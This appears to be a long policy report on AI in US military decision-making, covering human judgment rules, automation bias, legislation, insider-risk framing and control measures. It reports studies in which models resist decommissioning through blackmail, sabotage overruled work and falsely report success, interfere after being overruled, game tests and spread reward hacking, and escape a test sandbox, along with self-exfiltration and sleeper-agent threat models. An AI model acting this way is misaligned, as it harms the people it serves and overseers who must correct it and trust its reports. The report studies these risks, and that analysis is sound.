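In 2003, a Patriot missile battery whose crew was responsible for checking the system shot down a British Tornado aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and that the aircraft appeared to be heading for the battery. The battery received no identification signal from the aircraft and lacked its normal communication links to headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide, which was enough time to hold fire but not much time to identify the object, and they fired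 in what they believed was self-defense.

The Patriot case did not involve a wrong goal, but it shows the limits of a human veto. The crew had the authority to stop the launch but little time or independent information to judge whether they should. The same conditions would make it harder for a crew to stop a system that did have a wrong goal.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it came from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn looked for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft. After a first answer, they could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system and then decide whether to change their answer.

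People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust a system more without making them better at checking it. The difficulty of the task and the description of the AI system also affected the results.

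The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the effects may be larger or smaller for trained crews. The experiment also tested whether people could resist advice that happened to be wrong. A misaligned adviser could be harder to resist, because training on human approvals may teach it which mistakes people overlook.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than it seems. Suppose one officer catches 70 percent of bad recommendations. A second officer who uses separate evidence and also catches 70 percent would reduce the share that gets through from 30 percent to 9 percent. But if both officers read the same misleading summary, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. A headquarters could measure how many bad recommendations its officers catch by inserting a few it knows to be bad, as airport security services do with fake weapons in luggage.

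### The case for leaving the phrase open

The phrase's defenders regard its vagueness as deliberate and useful. In a 2016 statement that Tan cites, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. On a ship under attack by 30 missiles, nobody has time to approve each shot, and a rule requiring approval could get the crew killed. In a city, letting the weapon fire automatically could kill civilians. A fixed definition would probably be too strict for the ship or too loose for the city.

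Technology also changes faster than policy. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new AI policy can be out of date after six months. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official and co-authored the automation bias experiment, said his team wrote the directive to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about another revision because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability. That is a good reason to expect that weapons will work, but a system can be reliable without having the right goal.

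The defenders also argue that responsibility for lawful use stays with people. The defense official who spoke to NOTUS said it rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Commanders therefore can't blame an algorithm, which gives them a reason to ask for evidence of how a system behaves before they accept it.

Responsibility works best when it falls on people who could have prevented the harm. The officer in the targeting example could have rejected a bad summary but could not have discovered the objective the model had learned. The model's developers and the officials who bought it had a better chance of discovering it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The directive partly avoids this for autonomous weapons by requiring three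 senior officials to sign off on each one, but nobody has to do the same for a targeting program at headquarters.

Flexible wording can also work well when people exercise their judgment before activating the weapon. Suppose a commander releases a drone that carries two missiles and has fuel for 40 minutes, and a separate device disables its weapons outside a square five kilometers on each side. Whatever goal the drone has learned, it can make at most two missile strikes, both from inside that square. If the commander chose an area without civilians or friendly troops in missile range, even a badly misaligned drone could do little harm. Nobody needs to understand the drone's goal to set these limits, but something other than the drone's own model must enforce them.

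No such limit exists for advice. A recommendation can lead to the use of any weapon the officer commands. It also looks the same whether or not the system that made it is aligned.

### The Senate draft and the overdue revision

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific in its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. Liang reports that the draft would keep the phrase and require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The systems would have to allow supervision, include ways to intervene or stop an attack, and have fail-safes for returning to manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

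The draft would write the directive's review process into law and ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and takes substantial parts from another, Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The Republican majority accepted the text, which also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

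The draft's most important change for misalignment may be its wider scope. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the requirement from weapons to some software that advises people, but the draft does not explain what judgment would look like there. An officer might satisfy the requirement by spending 30 seconds on each of the software's summaries.

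The record-keeping rule would help investigators reconstruct the targeting example, especially if the records included the 380 targets that the system left out. The "logic" is harder to record, because the written reason a trained model gives for a choice may not be what caused it. The draft's incident repository could reveal a pattern that no single unit would notice, such as the same odd preference at five headquarters.

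None of this was law by early December 2026. The committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026) and sent it to the full Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's separate defense spending bill by Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee, still refers to the authorization act by its Senate bill number. The two chambers must agree on one text before the provisions can take effect, and may drop or weaken them.

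The Pentagon was also supposed to revise the directive itself by about 3 September, 90 days after a presidential memorandum ordered an update. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask what changes the department was considering. Three months after the deadline, news outlets had reported no revised text, so the 2023 version is the latest one publicly known. The department may have finished a revision without announcing it. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires it to brief congressional committees within 30 days of any change, but the briefing need not be public.

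Meanwhile, its new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin initial operations on 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained.

Tan wants the revision to explain how the definitions apply to AI agents and to groups of targets that change. Suppose an officer orders a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives 20 minutes later. The 2023 text does not allow "any tank of this model" to count as a specific target group, but it leaves unclear whether the swarm may hunt for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If this is allowed, the swarm decides which tanks those are. When it could not tell, an aligned swarm would stop or ask, but one that had learned to value destroyed tanks would have a reason to count every tank it found as part of the formation.

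## Is a misaligned AI agent more like faulty equipment or a disloyal insider?

Military rules for autonomous weapons mostly treat them as equipment, which armed forces test, maintain and recall. By contrast, armed forces vet their personnel, limit what each person can access, and look for traitors among them. An AI agent that can use email and programming software resembles both equipment and personnel in some ways. A company builds it, but it may read secret messages and make plans as a staff officer does. Since 2025, researchers and companies have increasingly argued that organizations should guard against AI agents as they guard against their own staff.

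### How armed forces handle equipment and people

When equipment fails, engineers look for the fault, correct it in every copy and retrain the users. After a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, US forces kept the Patriots in standby mode to stop them firing automatically. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the Army later corrected the system and trained its crews on similar scenarios. This approach depends on somebody acting on test results. The Patriot had performed poorly at recognizing friendly aircraft in many exercises before the Iraq War, and a Defense Science Board task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

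The military treats people differently from equipment, as in the US nuclear Personnel Reliability Program. Officials check the background, health and conduct of anyone who will work with nuclear weapons, and keep checking afterwards. They can suspend a person's access over a doubt, such as signs of heavy drinking, without proving wrongdoing. Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two must know the task well enough to notice an unauthorized act by the other. Counterintelligence officers look for people who pass vetting and betray their employer anyway, such as Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years.

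| | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Before use** | Tests against a specification | Background checks and interviews |
| **During use** | Inspection and maintenance | Limited access, two-person rules, continuing evaluation |
| **After a failure** | Recall and repair of every copy | Loss of access, investigation, prosecution |
| **Assumption** | Copies share faults and do not hide them | People differ, and some hide what they do |

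A misaligned AI agent could combine the worst of both assumptions, because all its copies might share a fault and act to hide it.

### The case for treating a model as an insider

The US government defines insider risk as the threat that someone with authorized access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models now fit this definition. Models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. Yet most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model that does the same damage.

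Pistillo and colleagues match behavior from laboratory experiments to familiar offenses. A model that secretly reported wrongdoing to outsiders could be leaking classified information, and one that copied itself to another computer could be stealing government property. They recommend testing models in the circumstances of their intended use, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if testing and monitoring miss something. They also want a list of behaviors that would disqualify a model from access. They call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The damage is the same, since a leaked file is equally harmful whoever sends it, but the causes and remedies may be very different.

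Comparing a misaligned agent to a disloyal insider is useful because it leads investigators to ask questions they would never ask about a worn bearing: what goal the agent was pursuing, whether it had altered the records of its own work, which other systems it could reach, and whether other agents were doing the same thing.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a misaligned model to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organization's goals. This is probably a closer comparison than a paid spy. The employee seems loyal, passes audits and does valuable work until an unusual situation arises. The survey goes too far when it says that no test before deployment can detect an AI agent like this. That claim is true only because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly in every such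 test.

### The blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence for the insider view comes from a study of "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in June 2025. In *AI breaks through to the other side*, Mawson (2026) reports that the researchers tested 16 models. In one experiment, as CNAS describes it, a model working at a fictional company could read employees' emails and send its own. It discovered an executive's affair, which it could use as blackmail to avoid being decommissioned.

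Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. In a more extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a room with falling oxygen and temperature, and models often let the executive die. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later study of AI agents that cover up crimes, notes that the Anthropic researchers themselves called this scenario "highly improbable".

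These percentages don't estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone, because the researchers gave the model a threat, a secret and an opportunity all at once. They acknowledged that a real deployment was unlikely to combine so many strong cues. Similarly, a police sting may show that a suspect will accept a bribe, but not how often anyone offers one. CNAS accepts the criticism but still counts the results as failures, because they limit what developers can promise about less contrived situations.

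Anthropic later investigated why its models had done this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted largely of conversations without tool use. They think a model without relevant training treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. One piece of evidence is that, in a related test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

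If this explanation is right, the blackmail reflects the stories in the training data more than a settled wish to survive. The executive would be no better off, but the developer would know what to change. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs that behave well. The explanation is less comforting for armed forces, because military machines that turn on their operators are common in fiction. CNAS warns that such stories may increase the risk in models used for defense.

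### What newer models do

The original scenarios have become poor tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a June 2026 replication of two of them, blackmail and corporate espionage, in which the models refused or hedged. It concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. The models may have refused or hedged because newer models have better values, or because they have learned how to handle those particular scenarios.

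Kutasov and colleagues report that after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to a blackmail test, its blackmail rate on the test fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. The low blackmail rate was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, just as a good security interview is weak evidence of an applicant's loyalty if the applicant saw the questions beforehand.

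In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios. In one, the agent works for an AI company that plans to remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. The agent has objected, and its managers have overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and used another model to classify the results.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of its 20 runs. It did so covertly in 11 of them, for example by making the procedure ineffective and then reporting success. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did. But open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in seven, but both told the team.

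This difference matters to a security officer because a boss can restart a job that an insubordinate employee stopped and reported, but may not find out that a saboteur faked a result. Most of the models that interfered in this experiment acted like the insubordinate employee.

The researchers caution against ranking models by these results. They searched deliberately for failures and developed the scenario mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have led different models to fail. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A model that sabotaged one run in seven would have about a 5 percent chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs. In 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, its output mentioned that the situation might be a test, but it sabotaged the work about as often in the other runs.

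Another of their scenarios shows how hard it can be to say which behavior is loyal. GPT-5.5 acted as an assistant to a fictional founder who was closing his company and concealing a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run it sent investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, refusing only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run it warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. The founder would call the assistant loyal in the first run and a traitor in the second, but the investors would probably disagree. A military agent would face the same difficulty if a corrupt supply officer gave it orders.

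Models have also broken rules in tests that did not script a betrayal scenario. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes another British evaluation in August, in which agents took unauthorized actions online.

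In the most serious case that summer, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Experts whom Mawson consulted attributed this to relentless pursuit of a task. One of them, the researcher Jacqui Muller, was less worried about the models' goals than about their capabilities. They had found weaknesses, combined methods of attack and crossed from one organization into another without a person directing each step.

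### Cheating that spreads among agents

A human insider may recruit accomplices. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents lead one another to misbehave, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was one session of a model submitting work, and about 80 percent ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade bypassing the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

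Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but other agents could still read the cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one after its review also cheated.

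Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 percent of agents were cheating at the end.

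The agents seem to have responded to code that worked and to signs that cheating was allowed, so this was not much like a spy ring. A message from the cheater recommending its approach had no effect, as 53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 of 84 without it. Even among agents that had seen no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this.

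The timing of a warning also mattered. After one warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted. At a headquarters, an officer's hurried approval might have the same effect as the "accepted" label. If several targeting agents shared a log of approved summaries, they might all imitate a misleading one, and a later warning might not stop them.

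The results also have limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70 percent, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record), but the habit did not always last. A fresh agent that took over with only written notes cheated 39 percent of the time, and in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. All the tasks were programming problems, so it is uncertain whether bad habits would spread in the same way among agents that plan supplies or rank targets.

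### Where the comparison with people fails

Investigators ask about debts, foreign contacts and past conduct because these help them judge how a person may behave. A model has no such history, and its training records are only a partial substitute. In other ways a model is easier to vet than a person. Evaluators can present it with the same temptation 20 times without it remembering the earlier attempts, and they can examine its internal activity.

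However, vetting the model alone would not be enough. Vaid found that the same model went from rarely cheating to almost always cheating because of a file it could read, with no change in its training. A security clearance for an AI agent would therefore have to cover its instructions, its tools and the other agents it works with, and officials would need to review the clearance when any of these changed. The nuclear program's continuing evaluation is a better precedent than a single check before hiring.

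The two-person rule depends on two people being unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time. Two copies of one model give little protection because, like the hundred drones with shared software, they may fail together. CNAS advises agencies to consider buying models from at least two independent developers to check one against another. The difference between Claude and the OpenAI models in Vaid's experiments suggests that this can help. But the five models with blackmail rates of 79 to 96 percent came from five different companies, so using different developers does not guarantee that the models will fail differently. Before an agency relies on one model to check another, testers would need to measure whether the two fail in the same situations.

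Deterrence may not work at all, since nobody can imprison a model. The threat of replacement may even backfire, because in Anthropic's scenario the prospect of being decommissioned helped lead models to blackmail. Vaid's data suggest that penalties might still deter some cheating. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. But they also learned from the same line that the cheat no longer counted as a success, so the penalty may have contributed little to the drop.

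Calling a misaligned agent disloyal may also claim more than the evidence supports. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) warned that some AI agents "may become double agents". A double agent secretly works for the other side, but a model that breaks a rule to finish its task, or plays a part it learned from fiction, need not be working for anyone else. The language of disloyalty could lead investigators to look for an enemy when they should be examining the model's training. It could also help the manufacturer present a defective product as a rogue employee. The official US definition of an insider threat is safer than the everyday word "traitor" because it includes harm that an insider causes unwittingly.

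### Controls that do not depend on motive

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposes a version of the insider approach that avoids the question of motive. He sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and begins with containment. He would treat models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, not because models are "necessarily malicious".

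His main principle is that the controls on a model must be outside it. Under this principle, the organization using the model decides what it can access and do, and keeps records that nobody can tamper with. No model checks its own work, and an authorized person can always stop a model mid-task. He also warns that an organization that sets one opaque model to watch another may end up with "nested black boxes". Microsoft sells AI systems and security software, so it stands to gain if customers agree, but the principle goes back to computer security in the 1970s.

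Limiting access may be the part of personnel security that transfers best to AI. An agent without permission to open the payroll system cannot change the payroll, whether a bug, an enemy or a learned goal leads it to try. Limiting access is less effective when the agent can do harm within its permissions, as in the earlier example of a targeting system that recommended trucks instead of guns.

Militaries will also face pressure to loosen the limits. CNAS points out that a capable analysis system becomes more valuable when it can read more data, and a planning system when it connects to command systems. A headquarters that tightly restricts its agents may be slower than an enemy that does not. Nadella's emergency brake depends on a link to the model, which an enemy may jam.

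### Accidents without a culprit

The equipment and insider approaches both involve looking for a bad component, either a defective part or an unreliable person. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some disasters have no such cause. According to his normal accident theory, accidents are inevitable over time in systems where parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw (complexity) and where failures also spread before people have time to understand them (tight coupling).

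Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons, beginning with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this happened within 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Each fault was minor, and the operators could not have known about them in time.

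The Patriot's second friendly-fire incident of 2003 followed a similar pattern, and a safety measure contributed to it. The battery was in standby mode because of the Tornado's loss. It reported an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and its operator switched it to "ready". The operator did not know or had forgotten that the battery was set to fire automatically, so it launched a missile that shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot.

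Rare combinations become likely when there are enough opportunities for them. US forces deployed 60 Patriot batteries, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which gave the batteries millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft. If one encounter in a million ended in a shootdown, two million encounters would produce an average of two shootdowns.

The spread of cheating in Vaid's teams also looks more like a normal accident than like treason. One test was wrong, an automatic check accepted any code that passed that test, and a shared record showed the result to the whole team. The model seldom cheated without these conditions. If a security officer removed the first cheater but kept the same check and record, another agent would probably soon cheat.

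However, normal accident theory treats harmful combinations as coincidences, so it does not account for the possibility that a system with the wrong goal will search for them. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone did this when it attacked the communication tower.

The theory may also underestimate how safely organizations can operate complex technology. The US Navy's aircraft carrier and submarine crews have excellent safety records with such technology, which researchers credit to habits such as deferring to expertise and learning from failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) finds both lines of research too narrow for weapons that rely heavily on software, and points to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop that software. If an AI agent learns a wrong goal in training, even an excellent crew would receive an agent that already has it.

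The accident view and the insider view can lead to opposite advice. Somebody worried about a disloyal agent would add monitors, approvals and locks. Perrow's theory is a reason to hesitate, because every addition is another part that can interact with the rest, as the Patriot's standby mode did. Slack is often better protection. For example, after the US stock market fell nearly 10 percent within minutes in May 2010, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre notes that nobody can call a halt in a war, so armed forces have to build such limits into their own systems.

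He measures the danger of an autonomous system by how much damage it could do before a person can correct it. If an agent can cancel 100 supply orders a minute and its staff take half an hour to notice a problem, it could cancel 3,000 orders before they notice. A limit of 20 an hour, enforced outside the agent, would reduce that to ten, whether the cause was a bug, a wrong goal or a misunderstanding between two systems. The limit would also slow the agent in an emergency, when a retreating brigade might need it to cancel thousands of orders at once.

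## What have defense analysts proposed, and what have governments adopted?

Limits on what an AI agent can do, such as a cap on how many orders it may cancel in an hour, protect an armed force only if somebody requires them and checks that they work. Defense analysts have proposed such requirements. The US government has adopted some of the vocabulary, including a term close to "alignment", but has published little about how anyone will test for that property.

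### What CNAS proposes

*Off Target*, a CNAS working paper from March 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to explain misalignment to a defense audience. It defines alignment narrowly, leaving aside whether the intended objectives are good for society, so a planning system that faithfully carries out a foolish plan counts as aligned.

The CNAS paper argues that armed forces have made limited use of AI mainly because models were not good enough to plan operations or run cyber campaigns. As models improve, CNAS expects a lack of trust to limit their use instead, because commanders who are unsure what goals a model is pursuing will have to leave much of its ability unused.

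CNAS describes several forms that misalignment could take in military service. A system trained to win tactical engagements might disregard the risk of escalation. A model might secretly store passwords or keep its access to outside computers so that it could act later. CNAS worries most about two failures that may be impossible to reverse. The first is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs where its operators can no longer retrain it or shut it down. The second is a misaligned model helping to develop its successors. It might write training data that favors its own tendencies, or overlook faults when it evaluates the next model.

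Armed forces may face self-exfiltration early because they are likely to use models with advanced hacking skills. As recently as 2025, CNAS did not consider it a pressing concern, but the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 used some of the skills self-exfiltration would require.

As evidence that misalignment can be hard to remove, the paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to behave normally until they met a certain trigger. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a flaw, but because the researchers planted the behavior, it does not show how often such flaws arise by accident.

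CNAS also points to developers' greater reliance since late 2024 on reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. This training strengthens any method that scores well, including cheating. Models that learned to exploit flawed rewards in one setting became more prone to sabotage and deception in others. When developers told a model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable, it still did so, but the bad behavior did not spread to other tasks. An acquisition officer who banned developers from permitting such exploits would have ruled out this remedy. CNAS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later released more capable models that misbehaved less than some of their predecessors.

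The paper's most practical recommendation is the control evaluation, in which testers assume that a model is misaligned and check whether the safeguards would stop it. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, receives the same permissions as the model, such as the ability to send email or change code, and tries to do harm without being caught. If the red team tries 20 times to smuggle a file out of a headquarters network and the monitors catch 17 attempts, the headquarters learns that it would miss roughly 15 percent of such attempts, even if it doesn't know how likely the model is to make one. Because people play the model's part, the result does not depend on whether a model recognizes the test. But a capable model may find routes that the red team missed, so a failed break-in is weaker evidence about the safeguards than a successful one.

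CNAS also wants buyers to be able to verify how developers trained a model. Cryptographic techniques can let a developer prove some claims about its training data without revealing the data. This would give a ministry some of the evidence it cannot get by observing the finished model, although CNAS acknowledges that the most important properties are harder to verify while protecting trade secrets. It also recommends test environments that closely imitate military systems, independent evaluators, government alignment specialists, and outside experts with security clearances whom agencies could call on in a crisis.

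Some of this work could be done under the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Congress had already passed. As CNAS explains, the act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. It also requires testing standards that intelligence agencies will apply before they buy models. The act does not guarantee that the tests will cover alignment, which will depend largely on the officials who write them.

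### The call for "military-grade" alignment research

Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) argue that the Pentagon is buying AI without a comparable investment in making it steerable and secure. Their essay, *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, appeared in The Wall Street Journal on 1 December 2025. They work for AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research, so it could benefit from the funding they propose.

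Their definition of alignment is broader than CNAS's. They want a system's objectives and reasoning to stay stable, predictable and faithful to the intended mission in new situations, over long periods and under attack. Of these properties, only faithfulness to the mission separates an aligned system from a misaligned one, because a wrong goal can also be stable and predictable. Stability would also make a wrong goal harder to correct.

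Rosenblatt and Berg ask the government to fund research that companies neglect and to set up AI research zones on federal land with alignment requirements from the start. They also want major defense contracts to require developers to devote computing power to interpretability, removing hidden triggers, and shutdown procedures that a model cannot bypass. The Pentagon was negotiating contracts worth up to $200 million each, so reserving 5 percent of each would provide up to $10 million. But a company could spend the money on research that improved nothing, so the contracts would also need to specify results.

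Some defense analysts argue that alignment work makes systems more capable, just as strict design constraints helped make the F-16 a successful fighter. This is partly persuasive, because a model that follows instructions well is more useful. But if alignment research always paid for itself, companies would hardly need contracts requiring it. CNAS gives a more balanced account, in which developers have commercial reasons to work on alignment, but competition makes it hard to divert scarce staff and computing power from the next product.

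The essay also warns that China is acting more systematically. It cites an $8.2 billion investment fund for the AI industry and Chinese policy, which has called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI since 2017. Neither shows how much China spends on alignment or how it tests military systems.

Using AI companies' vocabulary in defense may also do harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have replaced established safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives, which lower the standards for military systems. It says large general-purpose models should meet the same risk thresholds as other safety-critical equipment. The warning is fair, since "aligned" has no numerical threshold like the one-in-a-million level in the Pentagon's system safety standard. But the old thresholds are not enough either, because testers have no good way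 to estimate the probability that a model has a wrong goal. A ministry could add alignment tests to its existing safety requirements without replacing any of them.

### The source of "imperfect alignment"

In its artificial intelligence strategy, issued as a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026) wrote that it must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". CNAS quotes part of this sentence, which appears in a passage headed "Speed Wins".

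CNAS reads the sentence as a statement about AI alignment, but notes that the strategy does not define "alignment." CNAS's reading is the most natural one in a document about AI models. Elsewhere, though, the strategy uses "align" only for agreement between policies, so Hegseth may have meant that offices should not wait until they all agree. If so, he was not deciding how much misalignment the Pentagon will tolerate.

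The strategy sets specific requirements for speed but no comparable measure of alignment. It requires officials to make the latest models available within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. Officials must also report monthly on how fast they deploy AI, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. A team would have to run ten trials a day to complete the 299 needed to show 99 percent reliability before the 30 days ran out, and would have to start again with the next model.

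The strategy also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says the department now treats barriers in testing, contracting and other areas as "operational risks".

Deploying new models quickly can be reasonable, since an enemy may benefit from any delay and a newer model may be better aligned as well as more capable. But the balance of risks depends on what the model can do. If an office assistant can only draft text, its users can correct many of its mistakes, so waiting a year for a better one may do more harm than using it now. For an agent connected to command systems, another month of testing may be worth the delay.

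### From "governable" to "steerable"

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This principle covers misalignment from any cause, but only once somebody notices the behavior.

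The Biden administration's later memorandum on AI and national security used different terms, with a full title that refers to "the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence" (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*). Hegseth's strategy then promised "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the things the strategy discarded.

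On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders national security agencies to ensure that all AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each term.

| Term in the memorandum | Meaning | Closest idea in alignment research | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
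| **Reliability** | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. | None | Whether the requirement captures what people want |
| **Robustness** | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions. | Resistance to goal misgeneralization, in part | Whether "performance" includes pursuing the right goal |
| **Steerability** | Somebody can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. | Alignment | Who sets the objectives, and whether the system has adopted them |
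| **Controllability** | Somebody can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. | Correctability | Whether the system would resist correction |

Steerability comes closest to alignment because it concerns the objectives that a system pursues. But steerability describes what people can make the system pursue, while alignment describes what it is pursuing now, so a steerable system can still be misaligned. In Colonel Hamilton's drone story, the trainers could steer the drone to some extent, since a penalty stopped it from killing its operator, but it was still misaligned and attacked the communication tower.

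The phrase "internal behavior" is unusual, and the memorandum does not explain it. If it refers to what happens inside a model, testers would need interpretability methods to check it. That would go further than the Pentagon's lexicon, which defines alignment by behaviors and outputs. If it just means behavior in general, a system that gave the right answers for the wrong reasons could pass the tests.

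Alignment researchers consider it essential that a system not try to prevent people from changing it or switching it off, a property they call corrigibility. The memorandum's definition of "controllability" leaves this out and requires only that people have the means to monitor and correct the system. Hamilton's drone would have met this definition until it destroyed the tower, because its operator had a working radio link. The advantage of the official definition is that engineers can build what it describes, such as activity logs and an off switch outside the model.

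The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" may leave a gap. It covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or lost or leaked data, with technical malfunctions and enemy attacks as examples. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal may show no loss of performance, as with the targeting system that recommended trucks instead of guns, so an office that followed the definition closely might not treat that as an incident.

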